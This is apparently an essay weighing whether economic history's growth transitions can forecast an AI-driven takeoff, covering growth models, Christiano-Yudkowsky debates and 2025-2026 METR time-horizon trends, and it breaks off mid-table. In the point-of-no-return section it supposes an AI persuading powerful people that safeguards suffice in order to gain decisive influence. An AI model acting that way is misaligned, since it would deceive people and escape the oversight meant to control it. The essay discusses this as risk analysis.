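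Suppose technology improves by 1% per generation for every 100 million people, and schooling becomes worthwhile when progress exceeds 5%. Progress is 2.5% at 250 million people and 4.9% at 490 million, and nobody goes to school in either case. Once the population passes 500 million, some parents start to educate their children, who grow up to be better inventors. Progress speeds up, which makes schooling more valuable. The stagnant equilibrium, in which nobody goes to school, no longer exists, so the economy can't return to it.

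When the population is somewhat below the threshold, Galor and Weil's economy has two possible stable states. A stagnant economy stays stagnant, but one that already has schools and fast progress can sustain them. A lucky shock could move the economy from stagnation to growth before the population reaches the threshold. Galor and Weil mention this possibility without pursuing it. Because of it, even someone who knew the whole model couldn't be sure of the date of the takeoff.

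| Stage | Population growth | Technological progress | Schooling | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Slow, gradually rising | Slow, gradually rising | None | Flat |
| Takeoff | Rising quickly | Speeding up | Begins, then rises | Rising slowly |
| Modern growth | Falling | Fast | High | Rising quickly |

During the long stagnation, the growth rates of population and total output keep rising slightly. A forecaster with excellent figures could therefore have expected further acceleration, but could not have worked out from them where the threshold was. In Hansen and Prescott's model, total output grows at a constant rate until factories become profitable, so a forecaster would have had no such reason to expect acceleration. Accurate population data for the millennia before 1700 would help to decide between the two models, but the data we have are too poor.

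European growth after 1500 looks much like the takeoff stage. In the estimates Galor and Weil used, total output in western Europe grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, and population growth absorbed about two-thirds of the increase in both periods.

Schooling fits less well. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 5.2 years for those born in the 1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900, so most of the increase came after industrialization had begun. Research cited in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) found little or no increase in average schooling during the Industrial Revolution. Galor and Weil acknowledged that some of the period's inventions reduced the need for skill. Their education mechanism may help to explain why growth lasted and why families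 became smaller, but counting schools in 1750 would have given no warning of the takeoff.

*The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth* calls the transition in this theory an "inevitable by-product" of the way population and technology affect each other. It attributes differences in timing between countries partly to geography. So the theory firmly predicts that growth will take off, but a forecaster would need other information to say when or where.

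### The reward for inventing

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones modeled the loop between people and ideas together with changing birth rates and how well society rewards inventors. Roodman credits Jones with doing the most to fit such a model to historical data, using population and income per person since 25,000 BC. In Jones's simulations, the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth was a rise in the share of output paid to inventors.

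The hyperbolic equation gives a rough idea of how far such a change could move the date. Suppose doubling inventors' share of output doubles the number of ideas, so that a population of any given size grows twice as fast. If population is growing by 0.1% a year and the scale effect is 1, the formula reaches infinity in 1,000 years. Doubling the inventors' share shortens this to 500 years, and halving it lengthens it to 2,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Jones's simulations, but they show how better institutions could bring a takeoff forward by centuries, even if it was coming anyway.

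The change would be very hard to see in the totals at first. If growth rose from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, population after fifty years would be only 5% larger than without the rise, well within the error range of the estimates for 1700.

A forecaster might have looked instead at patents, prizes or what skilled inventors earned. England had a patent statute from 1624, more than a century before the cotton mills, so the law alone would have been a poor guide to the date. Nobody knows what share of output inventors received in antiquity, so we can only infer it from the growth it is supposed to explain.

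### Is flat output evidence of anything?

In all three models, a long period of flat output per person can come just before a takeoff, so it doesn't prove that no takeoff is coming. It isn't evidence that one is coming, either. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 put the chance of a takeoff within a century at 5%. If they thought flat output was equally likely whether or not a takeoff was near, seeing it should leave their estimate at 5%. To change it, they would need to measure something that would look different in the two cases.

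Economists also built these models to reproduce an event they already knew about, as Roodman points out about most of this literature. Hansen and Prescott used growth after 1945 to decide how quickly unused factory methods had been improving. They also chose starting conditions in which people used only farms, then compared the first period with factories to England after 1800. The model doesn't derive that date from earlier data. It does show how growth can change suddenly without a sudden cause, since the rules of the economy are the same before and after the switch. This refutes the argument that flat output rules out a takeoff, but it isn't evidence that England worked this way.

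A more serious problem is that we can always explain a lack of warning afterwards by choosing the right hidden cause. Galor and Weil noted that they could have made the value of schooling depend on the level of technology instead of on how fast it was changing. Many of their results would have been the same, but the takeoff would not have depended on population size. We could also invent a hidden build-up for Song China or the Dutch Republic that would have led us to expect a takeoff that didn't happen.

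The many explanations for the Industrial Revolution make this worse. Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, called its timing, location and cause "unsolved puzzles." Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in the published version of their study, wrote that nobody had previously used statistics to test the competing explanations.

A model with a hidden cause is more believable if it also predicts something nobody used to build it. Hansen and Prescott's model predicts that land loses value relative to output once factories spread. In the United States, the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. This supports their claim that production came to depend less on land, though the evidence came much too late to help forecast the Industrial Revolution.

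### High wages and cheap coal

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen explained the Industrial Revolution by prices that people could have observed at the time. British wages were unusually high and British coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent and use machines that replaced workers with fuel and equipment. Suppose a machine saves 100 days of work a year and costs 80 shillings a year to run. If workers earn one shilling a day, the machine makes a yearly profit of 20 shillings. If they earn 0.6 shillings a day, it loses 20 shillings a year, and nobody has a reason to buy or invent it.

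In *Why was the Industrial Revolution British?*, a summary published by VoxEU, Allen traced these prices to the growth of trade. London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, and firewood became scarce. Wood and coal cost about the same per unit of heat in the fifteenth century, but by 1600 wood cost twice as much, so Londoners built houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys suited to burning coal. Trade also raised the demand for labour, and workers in London earned several times what they needed to subsist.

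This account explains why machines spread unevenly. An English exile took the spinning jenny, the first machine to spin cotton successfully, to France in 1771, and the French government promoted it. But by the late 1780s France had only 900 jennies, while England had more than 20,000. The French government also hired experienced English engineers to build an ironworks in Burgundy that used coke, a fuel made from coal. The ironworks failed commercially because coal was too expensive there.

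Allen's argument depends on conditions in one place, so it doesn't imply that an industrial revolution had to happen once the world reached a certain population or level of knowledge. On this view, if England had had little coal, the key machines might have stayed unprofitable for a long time. Forecasters would therefore have had to look for warning signs in local conditions rather than world totals. The blog The Roots of Progress reproduces Allen's chart of wages relative to energy prices in the early 1700s as an exercise for readers in spotting where an industrial revolution might have happened.

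It is much harder to predict from these prices when an industrial revolution would happen. Coal was already the cheaper fuel in London in 1600, more than 150 years before the spinning jenny. Amsterdam had high wages too, so a forecaster would have needed to know that high wages mattered mainly where coal was cheap. Even a correct guess about the place would have been little help in predicting how much growth would rise.

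In Hansen and Prescott's model, high wages have the opposite effect. Factories have to pay those wages, so they need to be more productive before they can make a profit. If wages doubled and the return on capital stayed the same, the required productivity would rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Factory methods take one 35-year period to improve by that much, so the first factories would open a generation later. The theories differ because Allen's machines compete with handworkers, whose work becomes more expensive as wages rise, while Hansen and Prescott's factories compete with farms, which can survive high wages if landowners accept lower rents. A forecaster would have to choose between these theories before deciding whether high wages were a sign of takeoff.

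### A test across English counties

Kelly and colleagues tested several possible causes by comparing the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 across the 41 counties of England. Textiles had grown most in counties where wages had been low in the 1760s and where many men had mechanical skills. Together with access to markets, these factors explained about 70% of the variation. A county with 1% lower wages had about 6% more of its men in textiles. Literacy, the number of local banks and distance to coal had little or no power to predict where the industry would grow.

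Kelly and colleagues measured skill by the share of mechanics and toolmakers among men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, counted by county of birth. Most of these men would have trained in the 1790s, when the new mills could already have been attracting skilled workers. The researchers therefore also used the mid-eighteenth-century cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker, which they expected to be lower where metalworkers were plentiful. The results hardly changed. They also checked trades whose technology wasn't changing, such as shoemaking and food processing, and found that low wages and mechanical skill explained little about where those trades were located.

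The result counts against high wages as an indicator within England, but it doesn't settle Allen's comparison between countries, because industry could have moved to the cheapest parts of an expensive country. Kelly and colleagues also disputed the international comparison, arguing that unskilled English workers cost no more than French ones once you allow for their higher output. Highly skilled workers were cheaper in England, and some moved to France for better pay. Coal still mattered in this account, because centuries of cheap heat had helped England develop its metalworking trades.

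Apprenticeship fees are one of the more promising indicators because they were available before the cotton mills spread. Someone who collected them in 1760, along with local wages, might have guessed that industry would grow in the north and decline in the south. But Kelly and colleagues chose what to measure with two centuries of hindsight, and they tested where textiles grew, not when growth would begin. They also warned against reading their findings as a claim that low wages and mechanical skill caused the Industrial Revolution.

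The spread of steam power abroad would have been easier to forecast. Early steam engines burned so much fuel that they paid only where coal was very cheap. According to Allen's summary, they used 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and only 2 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth, a fall of roughly 2% a year. Suppose coal cost five times as much in a French town as at an English mine. An engine there would have cost as much to fuel as an early English one once it used 9 pounds per horsepower-hour, which would have taken 70 to 80 years at that pace. Someone with records of English engines could have calculated this before French output showed any effect from steam. A forecaster in 1700 would have had no such records, because Thomas Newcomen had not yet built his first engine.

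## Whether the precedent carries over to AI

People who use economic history to forecast AI argue that past transitions gave a certain amount of warning, and that an AI takeoff would be the same kind of event, so trends in AI and output should give about as much warning this time. The historical record supports only a modest version of the first premise, since population and output gave some reason to expect faster growth eventually but very little idea of when or how much. Even this modest version applies to AI only if an AI takeoff resembles the spread of farming and industry in the ways that determined how foreseeable they were.

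### A loop that AI could restart

Davidson makes the best case for the resemblance. He thinks the old loop between people and ideas broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. If AI systems could replace people in most work, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and output.

The argument depends on increasing returns, which means doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Suppose that doubling both workers and machines would double output by itself, and that the extra research also improves technology by 10%. Output then rises 2.2-fold, more than enough to double the inputs again, and growth speeds up. If only the machines double, and they account for a third of production, output rises by 26%, or 39% with the better technology. That is too little to double the machines again,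 so growth from this source fades. AI could make labour something people can build, so both inputs could double again. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also argue that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring increasing returns.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without a research loop. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he points out that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows much more slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, output would grow as fast as capital, and the economy might double every month or so. Growth would be exponential, as in his earlier growth modes, but much faster, and the growth rate would not have to keep rising.

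Davidson also explained why the resemblance can't give a date. Roodman's equation describes how growth responded to the size of the economy while more output led to more people. Using it to forecast advanced AI assumes that this feedback loop is already running, but advanced AI is what would restart it. The date depends on progress in AI, which the equation leaves out. Davidson noted that the method would have misled forecasters for decades, since the predicted date of explosive growth kept moving later. He concluded that the long record is not very informative, except in showing that growth could accelerate dramatically.

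This also limits what we can learn from the steady growth of the past century. If the loop has been broken since about 1880, we should expect constant growth until AI restarts it, however soon that happens. Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, builds a model with this feature, much like his earlier one with Weil. AI capability and technological knowledge grow at the same rate, so productivity growth looks stable. But AI capability eventually passes a threshold at which AI can innovate by itself. Growth then either settles at a much faster rate or keeps accelerating. Steady productivity growth in this model therefore doesn't show that the threshold is far away. But the model has the same weakness as its predecessor, since we can't tell from output where the threshold is.

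The new loop might not accelerate. As Davidson notes, each further 1% improvement in technology has taken more research than the last, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion partly for this reason. Suppose each doubling of AI technology doubles the effective number of AI researchers but makes the next doubling require k times as much research. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1.5, successive doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If k is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. We can't infer k for AI research from the historical growth record.

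In *Phase transitions and AGI*, one writer argues that Kremer's model provides a stronger theoretical basis for AI-driven growth than a series of growth modes does. If AI can substitute for labour, it could make up for slowing population growth and return the economy to its old hyperbolic curve. Another writer replies that growth would more likely jump to a faster rate for some number of doublings, until diminishing returns or something else ended the burst. Growth would speed up in either case, so the similarity between the feedback loops is better evidence that growth could speed up than of how far the speed-up would go.

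### Copying, measurement and investment

People multiply slowly even when their incomes rise, and children take years to become useful workers. Hanson gave rough cost estimates for machine workers in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Building the first computer copy of a human brain might cost many billions of dollars, but the first duplicate might cost only millions and the millionth only thousands or less. Companies could train a few machines intensively and copy the best, instead of training every worker for years.

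This difference in speed could matter even if AI-driven growth followed the same kind of equation as past growth. *Hyperbolic takeoff* separates the equation's two parameters. One sets the pace, and its value depends on whether we count in years or seconds. The other, the scale effect, has no units, so it might be the same for very different intelligent systems even if some run much faster. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, and all the remaining doublings together take about 3.2 times as long as the first of them. The formula therefore reaches infinity in a little over six years if the first doubling takes two years, or in a little over six months if it takes two months. So even if history gave us the right scale effect, we would not know whether to expect years of warning or months. We also have no evidence yet that the scale effect is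 the same for people and AI systems.

Measurement, however, has improved greatly. Suppose annual growth normally varies by 5 percentage points around its average, independently from year to year. The average over n years then has an error of 5/√n points. A forecaster can be confident that average growth has risen only if the rise is about twice this error, so detecting a one-point rise takes 100 years. If growth varies by only 2 points and jumps by 10, one year is enough. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that we would recognise a large acceleration in output soon after it began, though this would not help us predict it. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have recognised one so soon.

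Forecasters can also watch investment, because companies now spend heavily to make AI more capable, whereas nobody before 1750 was trying to start an industrial revolution. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that heavy investment should make progress smoother, because competitors will already have found the easy improvements. He attributed the sudden progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. Yudkowsky replied that inventors often make breakthroughs outside the areas that attract most of the money. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor for a tiny part of military research. If AI follows that pattern, total spending could rise smoothly and still give forecasters little idea of when the decisive system will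 appear.

### Choosing the comparison

Hanson puts AI in the same class as farming and industry because of how much of the economy it could affect. Most inventions affect only a small part of the economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one hardly changes total growth. He argued in 2008 that even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the US economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace human workers would affect almost everything.

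From this comparison he forecast how quickly the change would happen. The essay describes past transitions as abrupt and "seemingly unheralded", with growth speeding up between 60- and 250-fold each time. A similar change today would make the economy double every week to month. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. The warning is short because the essay scales the length of past transitions to today's doubling time of about 15 years. This estimate depends on the same few transitions and the same guesses about early growth as Hanson's growth-modes model.

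The growth forecast we draw from the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on how we measure the acceleration. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, starts with British output per person, which grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. That is roughly a 15-fold increase, which today would raise growth from 2% to 30% a year. But before industrialization, growth varied so much that years with ten times the average rate were fairly common. They are much rarer now. When Clancy measures the acceleration against the normal variation in annual growth, an equivalent change today would raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8%.

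Clancy's measure is a good answer to people who say that a tenfold acceleration shouldn't surprise us because it has happened before. It is less convincing as a limit on AI, because much of the variation in preindustrial growth came from things like harvests, which have little to do with how fast machines could replace workers. But nobody has shown that the ratio between growth rates should carry over either. We can therefore get forecasts of both 2.8% and 30% from the same event, and we need a theory of what AI will do to choose between them.

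We could also put AI in a class of more ordinary events. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) treats it as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, which included steam engines, electricity and computer chips. Growth stayed roughly constant through most of the twentieth century as automation continued, so this comparison suggests that AI might sustain growth rather than speed it up. The two classes overlap, since the paper's list also includes the spinning jenny, which belongs to the Industrial Revolution. Which class AI belongs to depends mainly on whether people remain necessary for some tasks, as they did after every earlier wave of automation.

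Hanson warned against assuming that an imagined feedback loop will transform growth. He argues that if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible loops, yet he counts only about five great accelerations, including some before humans existed. This is a good reason to doubt a merely imagined loop, but it applies less to Davidson's, because an earlier version of that loop probably helped speed up growth for thousands of years. Hanson's own loop, in which factories make workers, has support from standard growth theory.

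Hanson also doubts that one AI system will suddenly overtake everything else. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, so human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too late. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson 2023), he put the chance of a single system rapidly improving itself and taking over at well under 1%. He expects AI to progress gradually but thinks the economy could change very quickly once machines can replace most workers.

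*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to using past growth trends to forecast AI takeoff. It argues that we have good reason to look at similar cases when people are known to make a particular mistake, such as underestimating how long a project will take. Forecasts about AI have no comparable mistake to correct, and there is no general rule that a new technology must follow the pattern of earlier economic eras. The objection is strongest against precise forecasts, because there are so few earlier cases. Those cases still give some reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent.

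### Would output double in four years first?

Christiano expects output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, because a slightly worse version of a powerful technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful. Weaker AI should therefore transform the world more slowly before stronger AI transforms it in a year. He thought nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this rule. In a later discussion, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which the four-year doubling does not come first, at about 30%.

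Christiano had meant the test to describe something more abrupt than any past transition, but AI Impacts then found two apparent exceptions around the beginning of farming. He admitted that he had been wrong about the precedents, though he suspected that better data would make those accelerations look smoother. The test's threshold is also arbitrary, and an AI sector that grows steadily can end up on either side of it.

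*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on output until just before it transformed the economy. A comment on the post offers a simple model for checking this, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, AI output triples every year, and human output grows by 3% a year.

| Year | AI's share of total output | Growth in total output over the year |
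|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 74% | 102% |

Total output grows 2.2-fold between year 0 and year 4, then doubles in the next year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output grows only about 1.7-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast. In both cases AI output grows at a constant rate. Someone would have to measure AI output separately to predict the takeoff from the start, as with the small, fast sector in Hanson's model.

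Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that a slightly worse system will have a slightly smaller effect. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. If they produce 1,001, the number rises by about the same factor. The two designs are almost identical, but an observer who had seen only the first would have no direct experience of what the second could do.

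He adds that regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from changing output much. A program that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes years. A powerful enough AI could ignore such obstacles, so growth could stay on trend until the world suddenly ended.

Christiano replied that AI would probably take over its own development when it was about as fast as human researchers, not thousands of times faster. The time it takes for AI's abilities to double might then fall from a year to six months and later to three, which would give some warning. He also pressed Yudkowsky to say what they should expect to see before the end. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in world output, if AI had clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. But Yudkowsky made few predictions that anyone could check in advance. Steady growth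 fits his view and ordinary economic forecasts equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer his.

### A decisive moment before output changes

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people worried about losing control of AI should care about the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. For them, that date may matter more than the date when output accelerates. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI progress, but they might require different AI abilities and come after different delays.

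Before AI could speed up the world economy, companies might have to make it cheaper than human workers, build factories and robots, and persuade customers and regulators to accept them. To gain decisive political influence, an AI might need only to convince a few powerful people that existing safeguards were adequate. A single system could do that even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo didn't claim that political influence was certain to come first. He thought growth could also accelerate years before the point of no return, for example if AI became useful in industry long before it was good at politics.

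Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. Rapid growth in world output came much later, when it was already too late for many conquered peoples to prevent European domination. Kokotajlo later accepted that this case supported his argument less than he had thought, because growth was already unusually fast in parts of Europe. The example still shows that a small part of the world can gain decisive power while it has little effect on total output.

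Long delays between AI progress and economic growth would strengthen his argument. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable forecast. If they are right, we will learn very little from low growth about how capable AI has become. Kokotajlo agreed that AI companies' share prices would be a better indicator than world output, since investors can respond to expected profits before they arrive, but he still didn't think they would be a very good one.

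### How much a steady trend should change a forecast

An illustrative calculation shows how these disagreements affect the meaning of a trend. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast takeoff within some period. They think they would see steady trends beforehand 80% of the time if one were coming, and 90% of the time if not. After seeing steady trends, they should put the chance at

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18%

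If they see acceleration instead, the chance becomes

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 33%

Steady trends hardly change the forecast because they are common whether or not a takeoff is coming. Acceleration matters more because it is twice as likely if a takeoff is coming, but even then the forecaster should think a takeoff less likely than not. The next table keeps the 20% starting estimate and changes only how often a fast takeoff would follow steady trends.

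| Chance of steady trends before a fast takeoff | Chance of steady trends otherwise | Forecast after steady trends | Forecast after acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, AI nearly always speeds up visibly before a takeoff, so steady trends are good evidence that none is near. In the bottom row, trends are equally likely to look steady whether or not a takeoff is near, so they give no information, much like productivity growth before the threshold in Galor's model. We can't tell from economic history which row is right, because it offers at most two transitions, and scholars still disagree about how steady growth was before each. The answer may also differ between indicators, since AI capabilities could accelerate while output stayed on trend.

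Forecasters also start from very different estimates. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests this may be why the two groups still disagree widely even when they have incentives to find common ground. Under the percentages in the middle row, a forecaster who starts at 2% would move to just under 2% after seeing steady trends and to 4% after seeing acceleration. One who starts at 60% would move to 57% or 75%.

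## What AI trends in 2025 and 2026 can show

AI is progressing fast enough that a test like Roodman's forecast from 1700 takes only months. We can extend the trend forecasters had in March 2025 and compare the result with what AI models could do in November 2026.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to each AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. The professionals know as little about each project as a new employee would,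 so an experienced insider would probably be faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Extending the trend of March 2025

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model's horizon was about an hour. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbolic curve to the same data, but an exponential curve fitted much better than either.

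If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. METR's update for that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecast was right that horizons would keep growing, but after 20 months it was too low by a factor of almost four. The hyperbolic curve had fit the data poorly in March 2025, so it had given no reason to expect a speed-up.

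More recent data gave a better forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025. Other forecasters later revised their estimates further.

| Period or date of estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of 2025 | 210 days (7 months) |
| 2024 | 185 days (6 months) |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days (4.4 months) |
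| April 2026, two forecasters' estimates | 4 and 4.5 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave the April figures in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had previously estimated 5.5 months. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Starting from that horizon, the 135-day doubling time gives about 26 hours by late November 2026, and the 210-day doubling time gives about 11 hours. The first forecast is almost exactly right, though partly by luck, because METR changed its tasks in between. In 1700, by contrast, a forecaster who relied on the most recent growth rate would have done worse than one who used a longer average.

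A change in the doubling time is hard to confirm while it is happening. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. After a year, a trend that doubles every 3.6 months is only about three times as high as one that doubles every seven months, so a single measurement with an interval that wide wasn't precise enough to distinguish the two. November's figure of 27 hours suggests that the January forecast was reasonable after all.

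### Four forecasts from the same two numbers

Suppose we know only that the horizon's doubling time was 7 months in March 2025 and 3.6 months in November 2026. We could extend this trend in several ways, starting from a horizon of 27 hours. In the table, a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Assumption about the doubling time | May 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 7 months | 49 hours | 290 hours (7 working weeks) |
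| Stays at 3.6 months | 86 hours | 2,700 hours (1.4 working years) |
| Keeps falling by the same percentage | 97 hours | 32,000 hours (16 working years) |
| Keeps falling by the same number of months | 105 hours | Infinite since August 2028 |

In the second row, two years contain 24/3.6, or 6.7, doublings, so the horizon grows about 100-fold. In the third row, the doubling time is multiplied by 0.51 every 20 months. It falls to 1.6 months by the end of the two years, which contain 10.2 doublings. In the last row, the doubling time falls by 0.17 months every month and reaches zero after 21 months. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of about 0.25 and a finite-time singularity in August 2028.

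After six months, the third forecast is only 13% higher than the second, a difference much too small for METR to detect. After two years, it is about 12 times the second. By the time the forecasts differ clearly, they will be hard to test because METR would have to time people on tasks that take more than a year.

The date of the singularity also depends on where we place the seven-month doubling time. That figure is an average for 2019 to early 2025, so it may belong in early 2022, the middle of the period, rather than in March 2025. The doubling time would then have taken 56 months rather than 20 to fall to 3.6 months. If it kept falling by the same number of months each year, the horizon would be about 10,000 hours in November 2028 and reach infinity in late 2031. Progress clearly sped up, but the data allow a range of years for any date we derive from the speed-up.

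### A break or a smooth acceleration?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. The measures were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a mathematics measure, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The ECI combines many tests into a single score.

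Epoch AI used an out-of-sample test much like Roodman's. Before running the test, it chose forecast errors over the following six months as its main criterion.

Progress on three measures had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines forecast it best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This resembles a step up in the growth rate, as in Garfinkel's account of the Industrial Revolution, more than a smooth acceleration. But several accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

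Even if there was a break, this test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. Nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed, and Epoch AI chose where to divide the data after seeing the acceleration. To predict the break, a forecaster in early 2024 would have needed to know about the training methods companies were developing. The cause is also unclear, because companies made several changes within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and gave models more computing power to work on each problem.

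WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed one. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. AI ability in general might therefore have accelerated less.

### Could the tasks or the computing power explain it?

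Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if models improved steadily, their time horizons would grow faster in the easier range. This can't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025. It probably made earlier progress look too fast, in which case the true acceleration was larger than the fall in doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months suggests.

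Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than individual models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the error would grow as AI models improved.

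METR's choices affect the latest figures most. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks, so the 27-hour figure required new tasks.

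A more general objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that we have no scale of AI ability on which each extra point represents an equal improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. So "AI is accelerating" can be true on one measure and false on another. World output has a fairly clear unit by comparison, though adjusting prices over centuries is difficult. The objection is weaker for a narrow claim, such as that models learned to do ten-hour software tasks sooner than the old trend implied.

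More computing power could produce the same curve without AI improving its own development. Suppose the time horizon rises as a fixed power of the computing power used in training. If computing power grew fourfold a year when horizons doubled every seven months, it would have to grow about 15-fold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. No company could pay for that for long. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that growth in computing power has not accelerated.

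Companies can, however, change how they divide their computing power. Suppose a company raises the share it uses for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, while its total computing power grows fourfold a year. Its computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. Once the share can't rise much further, that growth has to fall back to about fourfold a year. If such shifts caused much of the recent acceleration, horizons could soon return to a slower trend, and a forecaster who assumed a feedback loop would be badly wrong.

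### Three findings about AI-assisted research

Direct measures of the loop would be more useful. Three reports from October and November 2026 address it, and their results at first seem to conflict.

| Report | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Speed of improvement in one company's models on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI |
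| Google DeepMind | Its own rate of progress, on an internal index | No significant speed-up |
| Epoch AI | Whether AI can invent a training method by itself | At best, 15% of the gain from a recent human method |

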